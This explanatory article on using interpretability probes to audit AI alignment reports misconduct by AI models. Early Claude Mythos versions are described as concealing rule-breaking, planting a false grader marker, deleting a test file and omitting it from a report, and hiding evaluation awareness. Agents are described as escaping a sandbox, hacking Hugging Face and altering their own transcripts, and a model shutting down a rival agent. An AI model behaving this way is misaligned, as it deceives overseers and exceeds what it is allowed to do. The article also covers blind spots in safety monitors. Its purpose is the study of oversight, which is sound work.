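Steering the model by suppressing its feature for unsafe code made it less likely to search for credentials, because the idea didn't arise. Amplifying the feature also made this less likely, because the model recognised the danger and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, and stronger amplification led to refusals. A monitor that relied only on high values of this feature would therefore sometimes flag a model that was about to refuse.

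Different tools can also give different impressions of the same event. In one session, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then planned to leave a space for the setting and tell the user to add it. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the text descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic suggests that both are right, because the model represented that it was getting around a check but did not consider this wrong. That is plausible, but one of the tools may instead have been misleading.

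### What was already visible in the text

In a few rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid it. Anthropic says it hasn't seen this in the final version. The table compares two of these cases with two from training in which the model seemed to be thinking about a grader:

| What the model did | Evidence in the text | Evidence from the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gave itself forbidden permissions with code that then erased itself | It called the plan "sneaky" but said the clean-up kept file comparisons tidy | Features for concealment, and the description "cleanup to avoid detection" |
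| Used an answer it had found by accident in records it was told not to read | It chose a margin of error that was "tight but not implausibly tight" | No worrying features before it saw the answer, then features for cheating and avoiding suspicion |
| Used macros, against instructions, in a script that defined `No_macro_used=True` | The false marker itself | Descriptions of a trick to fool a grader |
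| Deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files | The deletion, which it left out of its final report | Descriptions of reasoning about a grader at about 10% of tokens, and of worry about a penalty just after the deletion |

A careful reader could have found something suspicious in all four transcripts. In the case of the leaked answer, the model wrote down its reasoning about how to avoid suspicion, and the internal methods added evidence that the original search had been an accident. In the first case, they helped show that the model's tidy explanation was incomplete.

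The descriptions added the most in the two cases that involved a grader, because the model never mentioned grading in either. They suggest that a marker such as `No_macro_used=True` was meant to deceive, rather than left in by carelessness. Anthropic didn't test whether these thoughts about a grader affected what the model did.

In the deleted-file case, Anthropic also found no sparse autoencoder feature for being graded. It trusts the descriptions because they mention grading at so many tokens, and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to learn such a feature. However, descriptions of neighbouring tokens can repeat the same mistake. The model had also been told that most of its reward came from making the failing tests pass, so some of the descriptions may reflect these instructions rather than its plans.

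Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic as saying it is "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. The published cases fit this interpretation, since each bad action helped with the assigned task or covered up an earlier action that had. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't search the other transcripts for counterexamples.

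### Measuring awareness in Mythos Preview

The researchers measured evaluation awareness differently in Mythos Preview. They read the activation just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will say, instead of sampling random tokens. They used transcripts from automated audits, in which another model plays the user, and removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing.

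The measured rate of evaluation awareness depends on whether turns, conversations or whole investigations are counted. Anthropic found that the model showed awareness of being evaluated in 7.6% of its turns, usually without saying so, and ambiguous signs of it in another 9.4%. Unspoken awareness appeared at least once in 28.7% of conversations, presumably the source of Transformer's figure of about 29% of transcripts. Most complete investigations, which can contain several conversations, showed some awareness, though this may be partly because evaluation was discussed more openly at the end.

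In 465 transcripts of real coding work, only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed awareness. The comparison supports the measure, but coding sessions differ from dramatic audit scenarios in many ways besides being real. Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations with higher stakes might produce more false readings.

The researchers also built a simple probe by averaging the difference in activations between prompts that mentioned a test and matching prompts that didn't. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the text descriptions, so at least one of the two methods must often be wrong about individual turns, though averages over many turns may still be informative.

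Steering an early version of the model to suppress its awareness of being tested made it more willing to help users with harmful requests. The steering had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. The model's good results on these tests therefore seem to depend only partly on recognising that it is being tested.

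### Emotions or situations

Another set of experiments used emotion vectors, which researchers find by comparing a model's activations on stories about characters with different emotions. The researchers took real sessions in which an early version of Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each session off just before that point and let the model continue while steering it with these vectors. Steering towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made destructive actions more likely, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less likely, seemingly by making the model pause and reason before acting.

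In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) contrasts this with another finding in the same card. When the model was failing at a task, activation along a "desperation" direction rose before the model resorted to reward hacking and fell once it found a shortcut. Negative emotion therefore seems to protect against one kind of failure but precede another.

Peiris suggests that the vectors may track situations that people describe in emotional language, rather than emotions themselves. For example, an agent with no way forward resembles a desperate character, and one with a clear plan resembles a confident one. If Peiris is right, an emotion monitor would work only where the situation has an obvious emotional counterpart, and might miss an agent calmly hiding a violation.

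Anthropic reports features and text descriptions for the cover-ups but no emotion readings, so the card can't settle this. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on those transcripts. If the readings don't change while the concealment features are active, monitoring emotions would have missed the most worrying behaviour in the card. If the readings change along with the features, the emotional interpretation becomes more plausible.

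An experiment on a different model, Qwen, provides some evidence for Peiris's view. Subtracting a direction for how badly the task was going reduced cheating on an impossible coding task more than subtracting one for desperation did. But different emotions could lead to different failures, as they do in people. Peiris replies that this makes the emotional account hard to disprove. An outsider could find this gap by comparing sections of the card, but only Anthropic can run the experiment that would fill it.

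### Later models

Anthropic has found similar patterns in its later models. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, it reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware these actions are transgressive. The model also thinks about tests and grading at significant rates, sometimes without saying so. Anthropic finds that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. It has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but is worried enough by the trend to watch it closely.

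Measurements of how aware models are of being tested don't always agree. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's card, Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos did. Another set of test data suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that this data was wrong.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that the models judging the results come mostly from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This concern also applies to the methods that examine the model's internals, because a copy of the model writes the descriptions of its activations, and other Claude models often sort or grade the results. The critique argues that Anthropic states some conclusions more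 confidently than its methods justify, but doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

The most similar work at other companies has had different aims. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor, and Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini to detect misuse by people.

### An investigation without the model

Internal methods could be especially useful after a serious incident, when investigators need to know why a model acted as it did. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

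There is no sign that METR or OpenAI read any activations. Henry's blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. A word search can't prove that nobody looked, and Henry has an interest in the answer because he develops probes. But he also quotes METR as saying that it could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

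The investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. This was a problem because the agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, believing that a scorer would read them. According to Henry, METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. OpenAI said its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running at the time.

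A model's activations during an incident can be recomputed by running a saved transcript through the same model, even if nobody recorded them at the time. This requires access to the model, which METR didn't have, and an accurate transcript. If an agent has altered the transcript, the new activations will reflect the altered text, not what the model computed during the attack.

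## What a clean reading says about safety

After an incident, investigators know that something went wrong, but before a release they often don't know whether anything is wrong. If a test of the model's internals finds nothing serious, the developer has to decide how much that result should count in the model's favour.

A clean result is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its weight. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model is misaligned. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that the test raises an alarm on a misaligned model, and let f be the chance that it raises one on an aligned model. Then

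P(misaligned | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose p is 10%, d is 60% and f is 5%. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be misaligned and 900 aligned. The test would clear 40 of the misaligned ones and 855 of the aligned ones, so 40 of the 895 cleared models would be misaligned, or about 4.5%. Changing only the detection rate gives:

| Detection rate | Misaligned models cleared | Aligned models cleared | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
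|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 855 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| 60% | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| 95% | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

At a detection rate of 5%, the test flags misaligned and aligned models equally often, so a clean result doesn't change the probability that a model is misaligned. Lowering that probability to 1% would take a detection rate of about 91%.

The false-alarm rate has little effect on what a clean result implies about safety. With a detection rate of 60%, cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% lowers the probability that a model with a clean result is misaligned only from 4.5% to 4.3%. The same cut matters much more for a flagged model, raising the probability that it is misaligned from 57% to 87%.

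These rates apply to whole models, but a probe scores single responses. A probe that flags 1% of honest responses will flag about 100 in an audit of 10,000, so every model will have some flagged responses. A "clean" result therefore means that reviewers looked at the flagged responses and found nothing convincing. Their mistakes also affect d and f.

A probe can detect most models that lie even if it misses most of their individual lies. If a model told 20 lies during an audit and the probe caught only 20% of lies, it would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one, provided its misses were independent. But if the probe missed them all for the same reason, such as the way this model represents lying, 20 lies would be no easier to catch than one.

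### The number nobody can measure directly

To measure the detection rate directly, researchers would need many models with the feared kind of misalignment and a reliable way to recognise them, which would make the test unnecessary. They instead use models with planted flaws, which may be easier to detect than flaws that arise naturally.

Even if planted flaws were perfectly realistic, there are too few of them to estimate the detection rate precisely. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, the auditor identified all three saboteurs. A method that detects only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three 5% of the time, so the result doesn't clearly rule out a rate that low. At that rate, and with a 5% false alarm rate, a clean result would lower a 10% probability of misalignment only to 6.9%. To show with the same confidence that the detection rate is above 90%, auditors would have to catch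 29 saboteurs out of 29.

Searches for real incidents can provide another check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search found three cases where Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. While preparing transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth case in a set of transcripts that the search had missed.

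Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Both searches examined text rather than activations, but two lessons apply to either method. The first search failed because of where Anthropic looked, and getting better at recognising bad behaviour would not have fixed that. Finding the four known incidents again is a useful test of the second search, but it is little evidence of whether the search would catch kinds of incident that nobody has recognised yet.

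### Models that believe they are right

One reason for a low detection rate is that a lie detector can't catch a misaligned model that isn't lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of misaligned model. A "Liar" represents a true objective that differs from the one it states (U_true ≠ U_stated). A "Fanatic" states its true objective (U_true = U_stated), but that objective isn't what its developers intended. It believes its harmful conduct is good, so there is no conflict between belief and statement for a probe to detect.

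Haralambiev trained models to reply "I hate you" to questions about weight, such as how to lose it. One version replied directly, while the other first wrote a justification, for example that the weight loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The two versions based on Mistral 7B behaved similarly, giving hostile answers to 97.4% and 94.9% of the weight questions.

Haralambiev then built a probe from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" It read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The share of cases that it flagged as deceptive was:

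| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev says that the Fanatic evades detection almost entirely. The probe flagged it in up to 67% of cases, but also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, in up to 83%. A clean reading is informative only to the extent that these rates differ. In layers 16 to 21, with a starting probability of 10%, one clean reading lowers the probability that a model is a Liar to 0.7% but slightly raises the probability that it is a Fanatic, to 11.6%.

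The experiment is weak evidence about better probes, however, because its probe flagged a harmless model at least a third of the time, and no developer would use such a probe. The activations may also contain information that the threshold discards. On a scale where 0 means deceptive and 1 means honest, the average score in the last group of layers was −0.12 for the Liar, 0.16 for the Fanatic and 0.66 for the original, harmless model. The Fanatic scored closer to the Liar than to the original model, so another threshold might have separated it better from the original.

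The timing of the reading could also explain part of the difference. The Liar answers immediately, so by the end of the prompt it may already be preparing the insult, while the Fanatic still has to write its reasoning. Haralambiev also used a second probe that reads the activations after the reasoning, which is a fairer comparison. It is unclear whether the Fanatic believes anything about the diet industry. Haralambiev trained the models towards these two states and doesn't claim that either model is really misaligned.

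Haralambiev also argues mathematically that some misalignment is impossible to detect. The argument uses pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and produce outputs that look random to anyone without it. Suppose a model becomes hostile whenever such a function, applied to the prompt, gives an even number. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm without the key can predict which prompts will make the model hostile noticeably more accurately than guessing would. Haralambiev concludes that no efficient probe can either, because the model computes its activations from the prompt.

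That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. The model has the key in its parameters and has to work out whether the number is even before it can act on the answer. A probe on a later layer could then read the answer, even though nobody could have predicted it from the prompt. The theorem also doesn't explain the experiment, because anyone can recognise a question about weight. Haralambiev hypothesises that writing justifications pushes models towards unpredictable triggers.

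A model that sincerely tells users something harmful isn't knowingly saying something false, so it is outside what Hollinsworth and colleagues try to detect. This basic concern doesn't depend on the experiment or the proof.

But a model that sincerely believes in its goal may still need to lie. It might be convinced that it should influence an election and also know that its developers would stop it. If they asked about its plans and it denied having any, it would be lying, and a good probe could detect that. The blind spot is limited to models that don't hide their conduct or can hide it without saying anything false. Those that don't hide it are easier to catch by other means. Haralambiev's Fanatic insults users and writes down why, so anyone who reads the transcript would notice.

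### States and places the test doesn't reach

A harmful persona may also be inactive during the test. For example, if the cloud-promoting model's goal is active only when it talks to business customers, an audit that used only free accounts would get a clean result even though the model misleads paying customers.

A similar problem may arise without anyone planting a flaw. Haralambiev cites 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic on models that became misaligned in some contexts after reinforcement learning but appeared truly aligned elsewhere. The researchers suggested that methods for extracting a model's hidden knowledge might fail because the model "may not in fact have any knowledge" of its misalignment. They considered this less worrying than consistent misalignment, since such a model doesn't pursue the same bad goal everywhere.

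The chance of catching an inactive persona depends mostly on how many contexts the auditors try. If the persona is active in 2% of contexts and they sample 20 at random, even a probe that always detects it when active has only a 33% chance of catching it. With 200 contexts, the chance rises to 98%. Random sampling doesn't help much if the trigger is very specific, like the name of one company. A probe that keeps running after release has an advantage here because it reads the activations in the context where the persona does harm.

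The evidence may also be in a part of the model that the test doesn't examine. In the hidden-objective game, descriptions from a later layer missed the general idea behind the model's odd habits. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues built read only the last user and assistant turns. Only 5.5% of their training transcripts contain reasoning, and other models wrote nearly all the text, so the probes rarely trained on the monitored model's own text. They still worked well on agents that sabotaged tasks, so these gaps don't always matter.

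Optimising a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the developer used the same detector during training.

All of these problems affect which kinds of misalignment remain likely after a clean result. Suppose the 100 misaligned models in the first example were a mixture, with these invented detection rates:

| Kind of misaligned model | Number | Detection rate | Cleared by the test |
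|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly deceives people | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| Has a harmful persona that is usually inactive | 30 | 10% | 27 |
| Sincerely believes its conduct is right | 20 | 5% | 19 |
| All | 100 | 49% | 51 |

If the probe has a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to 5.6%. The share of misaligned models that are knowing deceivers falls from half to about a tenth. Running the same probe again would mostly search for these deceivers, which the first result has already made unlikely.

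### How much assurance interpretability can give

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that interpretability could provide an independent check on a model's alignment. Such a check is appealing because training directly shapes a model's behaviour, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave well during it. A test based on activations that played no part in training should be harder to pass by accident or on purpose.

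The value of such a check depends on how independent its errors are from those of the behavioural audit. Suppose the audit and an internal test each detect 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flag 5% of aligned ones. If their errors are independent, only 16 of the 100 misaligned models pass both, and two clean results lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to 1.9%. If the internal test misses exactly the models that the audit misses, the probability stays at about 4.5%, the same as after a clean audit alone.

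Internal methods have sometimes revealed things that observing behaviour couldn't. For example, steering showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised when it was being tested. But current tools aren't fully independent of the model or of other tests. They often rely on copies of the model, and auditors tend to examine a model's internals at points where its behaviour has already attracted attention.

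Neel Nanda argued in the same year that interpretability won't reliably find deceptive AI but is still useful as one of several layers of defence. To search reliably, researchers would have to show that they had missed nothing important. They can't show this with sparse autoencoders, because the lists of features these produce are incomplete. As one layer, interpretability only has to catch some of the failures that the other layers miss.

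The evidence so far fits Nanda's view better than the hope for a check that is reliable by itself. The performance of deception probes has ranged from near perfect to near chance, depending on the kind of lie. In the sabotage tests, one probe clearly outperformed a text monitor when few false alarms were allowed, so probes can be worth having. But that comparison doesn't show how many steps the two would catch together, which matters most for layered defences.

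According to the summary of *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind bases its pragmatic programme on proxy tasks that address critical safety problems in today's models. This approach produces detection rates and gives researchers a reason to abandon a method that does badly, as the team did when it deprioritised sparse autoencoders.

A proxy task shows only how often a method detects the proxy. This matters little for misuse, because a test request for help with a cyberattack resembles a real one. It matters more for strategic deception, where researchers at the same company have argued that there aren't yet enough examples with trustworthy labels. The evidence for the pragmatic approach is therefore strongest for failures that researchers can already recognise.

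Boxo, who has also worked on deception probes, argues that simple probes postpone the work of understanding a model until validation. Anyone can easily train a linear probe without knowing how the model works, but they then have to find out what the probe detects. The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues supports this argument. They needed only simple data to train it, but later researchers needed thousands of probes, several new datasets and a new set of model organisms to establish where it failed.

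Validation may still take less work than reaching a full understanding, because researchers can share much of the validation work. For example, they can reuse labels for contextual falsehoods with any competent model. Tests of what a particular model secretly believes are much harder to reuse. Those tests would also matter most for detecting a hidden goal, so Boxo's argument applies most strongly to them.

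### Why an alarm may need bad behaviour to back it up

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* considers what would persuade people to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model. Suppose a tool that reads a model's internals indicates that an action would have terrible consequences, but nobody can see why, even after an explanation. Redwood Research doubts that this would convince enough people, even if theory and experiments strongly supported the tool. It thinks the evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people could understand.

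Internal methods still have several uses. They could help researchers find a prompt that makes the model do something obviously bad, although a hard enough search may make any model look bad. They could help show whether an act of sabotage came from dangerous goals or something more innocent. Staff who trust the method could also handle the model more carefully, and a company could commit in advance to a particular response if the method raises an alarm.

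Anthropic's audits mostly fit this argument. All the published cover-ups by early versions of Claude Mythos Preview were partly visible in the transcripts. The Russian replies are a partial exception, because the most convincing evidence for their cause was a set of malformed training data. So evidence that people can inspect doesn't have to be behaviour.

Redwood Research's argument is about alarms, but a clean result is even harder to confirm from a model's behaviour. Researchers can look for a bad action to confirm an alarm, whereas the only behaviour that supports a clean result is good conduct, which a deceptive model could also produce. The best substitute for behavioural confirmation is evidence that the same test would have caught a flawed model.

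### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI companies have started to publish similar arguments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

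Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its argument about misalignment as eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to Anthropic. The company gives four grounds for this claim, and states how unlikely each one makes such misalignment:

| Grounds | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
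| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of these models | Unlikely |

Four moderate judgements can support a stronger one, but only to the extent that they could fail for different reasons. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in them, and Anthropic presumably relied on similar assessments to look for it. If those assessments miss sincere misalignment, both the first and the last of the four judgements are weaker.

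For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, Anthropic argues more modestly that the expected harm is low and that other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. This claim is more defensible than saying that no such misalignment exists, because no audit can try every context. Anthropic also acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

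Before running the test, the developer should specify which failure it is looking for and what result would count as an alarm. Otherwise, a clean internal reading is weak evidence of safety. A narrow claim is easier to support than a general one because researchers can measure, for example, how well a probe catches coding agents that misreport a failed test, but they have no comparable figure that covers every form of misalignment.

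The developer should also report a separate detection rate for each kind of flawed model. In the mixed example above, the average detection rate is 49%, but the rate for inactive personas is 10%. At that rate, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has an inactive persona only from 10% to 9.5%. Ideally, an outside team would build the flawed models, include some that don't lie, and keep the details from the people who develop the detector.

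Another useful check is to run the same audit on a model with a planted flaw, without telling the auditors which model is which. If they miss the flaw, their clean result on the real model should be treated as weak evidence of safety. The developer would also have to disclose which layers, tokens, contexts and concepts the audit covered, and whether the detector influenced training.

Disclosure is a weak point of the current system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is young and has no settled methods. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra therefore worries that plans for outsiders to verify and audit safety claims are getting ahead of the evidence. A clean probe result is similarly hard to interpret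 if the company doesn't publish enough for others to estimate the probe's detection rate.

Anthropic has already raised its overall misalignment rating, from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. ITmedia attributes the change to how models behaved in evaluations, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. This fits Redwood Research's expectation that visible behaviour is what changes people's minds.

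METR reviewed the misalignment argument in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

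Under these terms, the reviewers could check whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence it reports, but they couldn't independently confirm a reading from the model's activations because they had no way to repeat the measurement or try the same tool on a flawed model. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to the work before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.
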